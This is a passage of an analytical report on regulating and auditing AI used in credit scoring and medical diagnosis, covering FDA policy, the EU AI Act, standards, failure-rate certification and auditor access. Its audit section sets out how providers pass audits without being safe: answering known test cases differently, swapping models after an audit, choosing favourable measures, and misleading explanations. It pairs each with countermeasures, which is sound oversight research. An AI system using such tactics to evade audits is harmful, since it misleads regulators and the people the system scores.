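The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute concerns the purpose of the two axes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports them as a guide to risk and evidence, but not as a new way to classify devices or decide their regulatory route. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, also wants objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies could describe similar devices differently, and reviewers would have no common standard.

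That criticism seems right, and it applies to more than the axes. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the existing device classes. The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries. If a system needed a clinical study to say "you should go to hospital now" but not to say "people with these symptoms often go to hospital", companies would have a reason to choose the vaguer sentence even if it was worse for patients.

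The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing tools carry more risk, because patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens after the tool answers. In its example, a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. The example is sound, but it compares different outputs rather than different users. A doctor would be more likely than a patient to notice the same wrong advice about a dose.

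The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because such a general label could suggest humanlike ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers object because they doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, states license doctors, and the FDA regulates products.

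Doctors' groups are more concerned with who decides and who is responsible. In its response to the discussion paper, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. At its annual meeting in June, the AMA had adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. That policy is hard to reconcile with the far end of the FDA's first axis, where software acts alone.

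Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also told the FDA that developers should answer for the safety and performance of these devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for the model's own errors, since a clinic can't inspect a vendor's training data, but weaker where the result depends on local practice. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, the share of unresolved red alerts fell only after managers coached the staff, which the developer of GPT-4o could not have done from a distance.

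### What authorised devices had shown

Two studies have counted the evidence in the public summaries of FDA-authorised devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covers 903 devices, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) covers 691.

| Reported in the public record | Devices | Counted by |
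|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 of 903 (56%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| A randomised trial | 12 of 903 (1.3%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| Sex-specific data | 145 of 903 (16%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| Data on age groups | 117 of 903 (13%) | Windecker and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | 166 of 691 (24%) | Lin and colleagues |
| Demographics of the patients | 31 of 691 (4.5%) | Lin and colleagues |
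| Patient outcomes | 3 of 691 (0.4%) | Lin and colleagues |

People often quote the share of randomised trials as 2.4%, as the industry blog post *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution* does, but that is a share of only the devices with a clinical study. The two teams' results are also hard to reconcile, because Windecker and colleagues found sex-specific data for 16% of devices, while Lin and colleagues found demographics for less than 5%. Their lists of devices must overlap a great deal, so they probably used different definitions.

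The main defence of the FDA is that these summaries leave out much of what its reviewers saw. The manufacturer writes the 510(k) summary, which may be only a few pages long, while the full submission contains test reports that the company regards as confidential. The manufacturer may therefore have measured sensitivity even if the summary gives no figure for it. Some devices also don't need a clinical study. Software that removes noise from a scan, for example, may need only technical tests.

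This defence is a fair explanation for missing information, but it doesn't explain the 24% of devices in the first study whose summaries stated that no clinical performance study had taken place. It also doesn't help a hospital deciding what to buy, because the hospital can't see the confidential file either. The FDA's draft guidance advises on fuller public summaries and includes a completed model card as an example, which suggests that the agency also sees room for improvement.

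Recalls give some evidence of what happens after a device is sold. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. A recall doesn't always mean that hospitals stop using a product, since the FDA also uses the term for corrections such as a software fix.

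Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon revealed. But the recall rate is a poor measure of safety, because a device may have no recalls either because it works perfectly or because nobody monitors it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have made worse products, but they may also have had more customers to report problems and more staff to investigate them.

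### Models that hospitals build themselves

Hospitals also build their own models or retrain those they buy. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and then tested it without showing clinicians its output. A hospital that does this is partly the maker, the assessor and the user of the system, and the FDA may never see the evidence.

The law is unclear on models that hospitals build for themselves. A device is defined by its purpose, so a model can be one even if a hospital wrote the code. But FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers when they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and the duty to file a 510(k) generally falls on those who must register. A doctor who builds a tool for their own patients has a good claim to that exemption, but a hospital group with thousands of doctors has a less obvious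 one.

The FDA has had trouble extending its rules to similar in-house work. In 2024 it issued a rule that diagnostic tests count as medical devices even when a laboratory designs and runs them itself. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, reasoning that such tests are professional services, not products. The ruling doesn't settle the status of software, but a hospital could make a similar argument about a model it builds and runs only on its own computers.

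When the FDA has not reviewed a model, patients depend on the hospital's own checks. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models or had higher operating margins were more likely to run such tests. The hospitals least able to test a model may therefore rely most on evidence produced by others.

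A model built in-house has one advantage over many authorised devices, because the hospital can test it on the patients and equipment it will be used with. If the hospital sells the model to another hospital, it loses that advantage and is in much the same position as an ordinary manufacturer whose test data all come from one place.

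## Can loans and diagnoses be held to one standard of measurement?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main attempt to hold loans and diagnoses to one standard. In the US, bank examiners and FDA reviewers work from different rules, but the Act gives a company that scores borrowers and a company that reads scans largely the same list of duties. It sets no limit on errors or on gaps between groups, so two companies can both comply and still have very different results.

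### Two routes to "high-risk"

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Credit scoring is high-risk because Annex III lists it. The entry covers judging the creditworthiness of a "natural person", so it excludes models for loans to companies. It also excludes fraud detection. A listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Credit scoring is profiling, so few consumer lenders can use that exception.

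Medical AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, or to assess a product in which it is a safety component. Most diagnostic software meets that condition. Device makers can assess the lowest-risk devices themselves, so AI in those devices isn't high-risk by this route. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

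| | Consumer credit scoring | Most diagnostic software |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Its use is on the Annex III list | It is a device that needs an outside check |
| Who checks it before use | The provider itself | A notified body |
| Assessment of effects on people's rights | The lender must do one | Usually not required |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets the law. For credit scoring, the provider reviews its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration and registers the system. A bank that builds its own model therefore assesses that model itself. The national financial supervisor can investigate later but doesn't approve the model first.

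A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. When it assesses a diagnostic device, it must also check that the device meets the AI Act's requirements. It can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and as a last resort inspect the model itself. The diagnostic system is therefore checked by a second assessor before anyone uses it, whereas the credit model may have only one.

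### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and by 12 months for products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

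Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one copy of a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to other hospitals without meeting the new duties. Existing device law still applies, but the company has a reason not to change the design much. Even without that incentive, more than 100 healthcare organisations kept using Epic's first sepsis model after a better version came out.

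The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law normally forbids companies from processing sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A bank that bought its credit model can now use ethnicity data to test it for bias, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must already examine their data for bias.

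The company must show that the sensitive data are strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect applicants, but they make the bias test hard to repeat. A strict reading would stop a bank from giving the records to an outside assessor, and a year later the records might no longer exist. If the bank kept anonymous totals for each group, someone else could at least recalculate the gaps between groups.

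In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the medical device laws to Section B of the Act's Annex I, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to similar amendments in Parliament because they would leave medical AI with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful duties. Device makers wanted a single route to compliance. According to their trade group, MedTech Europe, Parliament supported them, but the national governments' preference for parallel rules prevailed. The final text moved only machinery, and Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* confirms that medical devices remain fully within the Act.

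The AI Act's high-risk requirements may not continue to apply to medical AI. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission's separate proposal to revise device law would still lift the high-risk requirements from medical AI, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. Parliament aims to vote on that proposal early in 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report.

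Health Action International has the better argument on substance. The European Parliament and Council say the Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product law without duplicating it. But a maker preparing for August 2028 can't be sure which duties will still exist by then.

### Seven articles without a number

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the duties in Articles 9 to 15, with the latest changes marked.

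| Article | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for bias | How large a disparity is too large |
| 11, documentation | Describe the design, data and tests | How many test cases are enough |
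| 12, records | Make the system log events automatically | How often anyone should review the logs |
| 13, information for users | State the accuracy, the limits and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Which groups to report |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | How many errors reviewers should catch |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it | What level is appropriate |

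Article 9 comes closest to setting a pass mark, because it requires thresholds to be set before testing, but the provider chooses them. Suppose two lenders test the same credit model, which catches 60% of would-be defaulters and approves one group 0.86 times as often as another. The model passes at the first lender, which required at least 55% and 0.8, but fails at the second, which required at least 65% and 0.9. Both lenders have followed Article 9, but the one with higher standards has a failed test on record.

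The legislators had reason to avoid numbers, since the same articles also cover exam marking, border control and hiring, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. They left the detail to technical standards.

### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal. High-risk systems that follow it are presumed to meet whichever requirements in Articles 9 to 15 it covers, as the European Commission explained in its request to the standards bodies. The Commission reviews each standard before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

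CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that write standards supporting the Act, published the first one, EN 18286, in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. But EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. Estonia's standards body, EVS, notes that it mainly supports Article 17, so it doesn't fill the gaps in the table.

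In July 2026 the standards closest to those gaps were still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, includes European drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, some concern measurement, including the bias draft, which covers "concepts, measures and requirements", and another on ways to evaluate computer vision. International drafts cover measuring classifier performance and testing language systems. None of the listed drafts is specifically about credit scoring.

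A standard method for calculating sensitivity would be useful, but it wouldn't set a minimum sensitivity. If the final versions specify only methods, two assessors will calculate the same figure and still have no shared rule for deciding whether it is good enough.

The standards bodies are also hurrying. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if national members respond well to the earlier consultation. Their comments are then not addressed until the next version. The deadlines make this understandable, but a first edition could contain a fault that somebody has already pointed out, and companies that follow it would still get the legal presumption.

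### A certified organisation or a tested product

Some companies will instead point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it, which shows that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. The auditor doesn't have to measure how well the company's product works, such as how many cancers it finds.

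Suppose a certified lender's procedure requires staff to test each credit model every quarter and report any drop in AUC of more than 0.03. If the auditor finds that staff did the tests and sent the reports, the lender can keep its certificate whether its model's AUC is 0.65 or 0.85. A test of the model itself may show that this year's version works well, but not whether anyone would notice if next year's version didn't.

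Many of the failures in earlier sections, including the Dutch benefits office's false statement about its own model, were at least partly failures of management. A well-run management system might have caught them. But a bank or hospital shouldn't accept a management certificate, or conformity with EN 18286, as evidence that an AI system is accurate.

### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes testing the product against a numerical limit on failures. The approach comes from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The proposal has two stages, and the regulator is responsible for the first.

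The regulator publicly sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions in which that limit applies. Engineers can't derive either number from the system. For a car's emergency brake, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility.

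The developer then tests the system without needing to look inside it.

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly, such as one with a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly altered copies within the agreed range, and record the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy.
3. Check whether these values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Use the curve to estimate how often a random alteration would produce the wrong answer.
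4. Repeat this for a random set of images and average the results.
5. Add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The regulator can also divide the permitted failures between conditions. Suppose an X-ray system is allowed to fail on up to 0.1% of images, and it fails on 0.05% of clear images and 0.5% of blurred ones. If 10% of a hospital's images are blurred, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.095%, and the system passes. At a second hospital, where 20% are blurred, the rate is 0.14% and it fails. If the certificate named the conditions, the second hospital would know from reading it that it can't rely on the first hospital's result.

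In the braking example, Levy and Perl describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate, and the procedure is far from able to verify the limit they set. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. To reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the system never failed. At a million images a second, the test would take roughly 73,000 years. The limit is also set per hour of driving, while the test measures failures per image.

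Ordinary limits are more practical. If the limit is 5% and the measured rate is 3%, about 5,800 cases are enough. The formula is very cautious, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, so it can reject systems that are safe enough.

The method's formal guarantee also depends on the values following a bell curve, which they often don't for language models with random typing errors. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, the method gave 94.44% where the exact answer was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is 5%, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

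The most serious limitation for diagnosis is that the first step uses only images the system already gets right. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 cancers, and a small alteration to an image of any of the other 80 has a 0.1% chance of making it miss that cancer. The procedure would report a failure rate of about 0.1%, although the model misses a fifth of cancers. The certificate measures stability, so a hospital would still need an ordinary test of sensitivity.

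### Braking and lending

*Bounding the Black Box* opens with AI that decides who receives a loan, but its worked example, a car braking for pedestrians, is much easier to judge. Anyone can check the image to see whether a pedestrian was there, and everyone agrees that the car should brake if so, while people disagree about what counts as a failed loan decision.

If a lender approves 100 people who each have a 5% risk of default, about five will default even if the model estimates every risk perfectly, so a default isn't necessarily a failure of the model. Lenders and applicants also care about different errors, so the regulator would have to choose one δ for bad loans and another for wrongful refusals.

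A lender can't measure its rate of wrongful refusals if it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the regulator allows wrongful refusals for at most 5% of all applicants. With the outcomes of all 200 missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the regulator can't tell whether the lender meets the limit. Testing a million applications at the same refusal rate would leave that range unchanged, because a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance.

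The range of conditions is also harder to define. A little glare shouldn't change whether a system detects a pedestrian in the road. But if a lender refuses people whose debt payments exceed 43% of income, applicants at 42.9% and 43.1% should get different answers. A test that counts every such difference as a failure would penalise the lender for applying its own rule.

The approach does work for changes that should make no difference. A regulator could require that a language model's decision flip in fewer than 1% of cases when an application is reworded without changing its meaning. The lender can measure that without knowing who would have repaid. It would be a useful minimum, but a lender that refused everyone would pass. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from the certificate, so a stable model could also refuse one group far too often.

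### What a number measures

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explain why the same number can't simply be carried from one use to another. Fairness, creditworthiness and health need are what social scientists call constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so an assessor has to infer them from something observable, and the inference can be wrong. This happened with the US health software that predicted cost, which used spending as a measure of need.

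Wallach and a larger group of co-authors applied the idea to generative AI in 2025. They separate four levels that evaluators often conflate. The last row below uses invented figures from earlier sections.

| Level | Loans | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Broad idea | Fair lending | Fair screening |
| Exact definition | People who would repay are equally likely to get a loan | People with cancer are equally likely to have it found |
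| Measuring instrument | Wrongful refusals in each group, with an assumption about refused applicants | Sensitivity in each group, checked by biopsy and follow-up |
| Result | 15% and 6.7% | 90% and 80% |

Someone who thinks fair lending means equal approval rates disagrees with the second row, and more data won't settle the disagreement. If an assessor goes straight from the broad idea to the result, it looks like a dispute about statistics. The gaps in the last row aren't comparable, because one is in loan refusals and the other is in missed cancers.

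Aviation has had the same problem despite its strict limits. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, largely as its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong. Levy and Perl recognise a similar risk in their own proposal, since if the range of conditions were badly chosen, a system would be certified against a flawed measure.

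### One threshold or many

The case for common thresholds is mainly about who sets the limit and whether products can be compared. If the regulator sets no limit, the company sets its own, perhaps after an informal look at the results. Buyers can't compare two products that passed different tests, and people harmed by a system have no number to hold the company to. A small vendor also benefits from knowing the target before it spends money on development. If a published limit is wrong, people can challenge it and change it.

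The argument against a single standard is that it can reject good systems and approve bad ones if it ignores how they are used. Suppose regulators required a positive predictive value of at least 40% for both loans and diagnoses. The invented loan model from the first section would barely pass at its 20% threshold. The NHS breast-screening AI, at about 14%, would fall far short, as would the human reader it was compared with. In screening, a low predictive value can be acceptable because a false alarm usually leads to more tests.

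Companies can also meet a limit in harmful ways. A lender can meet a minimum sensitivity by refusing more people, and a company can meet a maximum gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. Using several limits together helps. A rule for breast screening could require a minimum sensitivity in every group and a maximum recall rate, so that a company couldn't pass by recalling everybody.

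It therefore seems a mistake to set a single threshold for both loans and diagnoses, though a single threshold for all breast-screening systems in one country seems reasonable. The strongest part of *Bounding the Black Box* is its requirement that the regulator choose the limit publicly and before the test. This requirement doesn't depend on the aviation figures or the bell curve. Under the AI Act, the lender instead chooses the limit for its own credit model.

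Even one shared limit is harder to set for credit, because lenders serve different customers. A maximum default rate would discourage lending to riskier borrowers, most of whom repay. Regulators could start with limits that don't require knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, such as a maximum flip rate or a maximum error in predicted defaults among approved borrowers.

### Rules both fields could share

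Assessors can measure loan and diagnosis systems in the same way but set different pass marks for each. Much of the disagreement in earlier sections came from choices that a common rule could settle.

| Common rule | In lending | In diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome and the follow-up period | Three missed payments within 12 months | Cancer found at screening or in the following three years |
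| Draw cases from the intended use, and none from development | All applications in a recent period, including refusals | All patients examined in a recent period |
| Count cases with no known outcome, and give best and worst results | Refused applicants | Patients with no biopsy or follow-up |
| Give a 95% interval, and pass a system only if all of it meets the limit | Errors in predicted defaults | Sensitivity and specificity |
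| Report the number of cases and outcomes in each group | Defaults among younger borrowers | Cancers among women with dense breasts |
| Fix the threshold before the test and state the harms it trades off | Good borrowers refused per default avoided | Healthy women recalled per cancer found |

The first rule would have prevented the confusion over the NHS system's two sensitivity figures. The third would stop a lender from presenting results for approved borrowers as results for all applicants. The fourth follows the approach in RISED and would make "inconclusive" an official result. Companies may dislike this because they would have to pay for a larger test.

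The EU already has ways to set such rules. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance, including a template, on how providers should plan to monitor their systems after sale. It must also ask for standards that cover the AI Act and product law together, so that a device maker can follow one set. These could specify the same reporting format for every high-risk system.

The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documents, and notified bodies have to accept it. The form is reasonable for describing a company's procedures. But a small vendor's model can score as many people as a large bank's, so the form should still include the number of test cases, the missing outcomes and the intervals.

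## How can an outside auditor check the results?

A company can follow a standard reporting format and still report wrong numbers, so an outside auditor has to be able to check them. What the auditor can discover depends on who pays them, what they can see, and whether the company knows which test cases they will use.

### Who does the checking

A lender's own validators can usually see the model, the data and the developers' notes, but they depend on the lender for their jobs. An outside audit firm is more independent, but a developer that pays for the audit also chooses the firm and negotiates the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, points out that the public rarely sees these contracts. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

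A regulator can often demand records, as bank examiners do, but it has many companies to watch. Independent researchers choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually have no right to the data. Researchers at the University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospital used it. Some auditors fall between these types. A notified body in the EU's conformity assessment, for example, charges the maker a fee but applies rules that the maker didn't write.

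The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

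### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into several types. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only submit cases and see the answers. "White-box" access covers the model's internals, such as the weights it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including its code, its data and the developer's own test results.

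| The auditor has | They can test | They still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the claims are complete and agree with each other | Whether the claims are true |
| Queries to the system | Flip rates, paired cases, and accuracy on the auditor's own cases | How the system treats kinds of case that nobody tried |
| The developer's test data | Whether the reported figures are right, including for subgroups | Whether the developer left out awkward cases |
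| Training data and development records | Leakage, biased labels, a poor choice of target, and failed tests that the developer didn't report | What the finished model does with what it learned |
| Model internals | Whether the model uses a stand-in for race, or a marker in the corner of an X-ray | How staff will use the output |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor needs at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. They also say the answers to the auditor's queries are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the company gives the auditor the same system its customers get.

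Even if an auditor's queries reveal no fault, the system may still have one. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses everyone who works for a particular employer, and those people make up one in 10,000 applicants. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for employers whose staff had unusual results. Examining the model's internals might also help, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect.

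*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a few weeks of queries with limited access to private documents, and the highest is continuous verification designed to catch active deception. Audits at the lower two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. The proposal is for developers of general-purpose models, but a bank or hospital reading an audit report would also benefit from knowing what the auditor could see.

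### How to pass without being safe

| Way to pass | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a favourable measure or group | Register the measures, groups and limits before the test | The company may have run the test privately first |
| Pick a favourable period | Let the auditor choose, or include every month | Older results may come from an older version |
| Prepare for known test cases | Keep the test set sealed, or hide it among many other cases | Cases leak if auditors reuse them |
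| Show the auditor a different version | Record the version's fingerprint and re-run random live decisions | Hosted models can change without notice |
| Give a harmless explanation | Change the fact it cites and run the case again | The check covers only the cases tried |

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes companies adding or dropping groups until a measure looks good, or searching for a measure that the model passes. A company can do such a search without publishing false figures. For example, a lender whose model had equal sensitivity and predictive value in two groups could publish those figures and leave out the unequal false positive rates.

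A lender can also make its results look acceptable by choosing which period to report. Suppose its true approval-rate ratio is 0.78, but random variation gives the measured ratio a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.8 in any month. The chance that at least one month in a year looks acceptable is 1 − (5/6)^12, or 89%.

A company that knows the test cases can pass an audit by changing its answers to them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the company must change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers, where *d* is the gap in approval rates between two groups, *ε* is the largest gap the auditor allows, and *n* is the number of cases in the smaller group. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from each group, and the model approves 76% of one and 88% of the other. If the limit is 10 percentage points,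 the company can pass by turning four refusals in the first group into approvals.

The auditor can plant cases for which they already know the system's real answers, perhaps because they submitted the same cases earlier as an ordinary customer. But if the company changes four of 400 answers, 20 planted cases have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the four.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer many more cases than the auditor will use. The auditor then retrieves a selection of the answers with a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones. Suppose the company answers 20,000 applications and the auditor retrieves 400 of the answers. To be 95% sure of passing, the company would have to change roughly 800 answers, because it must allow for an unlucky selection. That is 4% of all answers, enough for the auditor to catch the company through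 the 20 planted cases more than half the time.

Companies respond to tests they know about. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. This made its service appear to have fewer scam advertisements than it did.

A company can also answer the audit honestly with a compliant model and then replace that model afterwards, as *Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains. If the model runs from a file, the auditor can record the file's hash and check later that it still matches. The auditor can also re-run a random sample of real decisions. If the live system differs on 1% of cases, 300 re-runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. *Fairness Auditing* cites a proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy based only on queries can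 beat random sampling.

It is harder to tie an audit to a fixed configuration when the system is a hosted language model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, followed six model names for two months and collected 69,600 observations of the configuration code that OpenAI returns with its answers. None of the names, including the dated versions, kept a configuration stable enough to tie an audit to. A new code may not mean that the model's decisions have changed, but an outsider can't tell from the code whether they have.

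Another option is to fingerprint the model's behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this by repeatedly asking a model for one-token answers and comparing how often each answer appears. It also cites an earlier test in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the official version. A bank that rents a model from such a service could be using a different version from the one its auditor tested.

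Explanations can mislead, like test results. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a company can manipulate common explanation methods to make a harmful decision appear to have an innocent basis. If a lender's system refuses people because of their neighbourhood but the explanation lists their debts as the reason, an auditor can test the explanation by lowering the debts in an application and checking whether the system still refuses it.

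### New York City's hiring audits

The best-studied compulsory bias audit is in hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results by sex and race, and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, so an employer can report large disparities and keep using the tool.

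For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the lack of a posted report "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may be different elsewhere.

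Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result can give evidence to people who sue the employer, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

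Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. That isn't directly comparable with nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. They also found serious faults in the audits.

- Some audits used randomly generated scores instead of real candidates' results. Random scores show almost no difference between large groups, whatever the real tool does.
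- In 83% of audits, some candidates' sex or race was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 candidates known to be in one group, and half of the most successful group. The ratio is 0.9. If another 30 candidates of unknown race all belonged to the first group, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15.
- For tools that score candidates, the law counts how many in each group score above the median. If 52% of one group and 48% of another do so, the ratio is 0.92. But an employer that interviews only the top 10% might be selecting 12% of the first group and 8% of the second, a ratio of 0.67.
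- Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had examined 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, which shows that assessors can disagree about identical documents. Of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right agency. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

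The clearest lesson for lending and medicine is that regulators need a list of the systems in use, including those whose owners think they are exempt. The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, so researchers can count how many lack a clinical study, but they can't do this for credit models or for models that hospitals build themselves. Auditors should also test at the threshold the company actually uses. Missing data on race would be an even bigger problem for most US loans, because lenders generally can't collect it. A hospital can often find out who had the disease, so an audit can check whether a diagnostic tool was right. This is an advantage over the hiring audits, which compare selection rates but never check whether the tool chose good workers.

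### Proving a result without revealing the model

An auditor can use cryptography to check a model that a company keeps secret. The company first makes a "commitment" to the model and the data, which works like a hash and stops it from swapping either later. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives a stated result on the committed data. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the model or any applicant's records.

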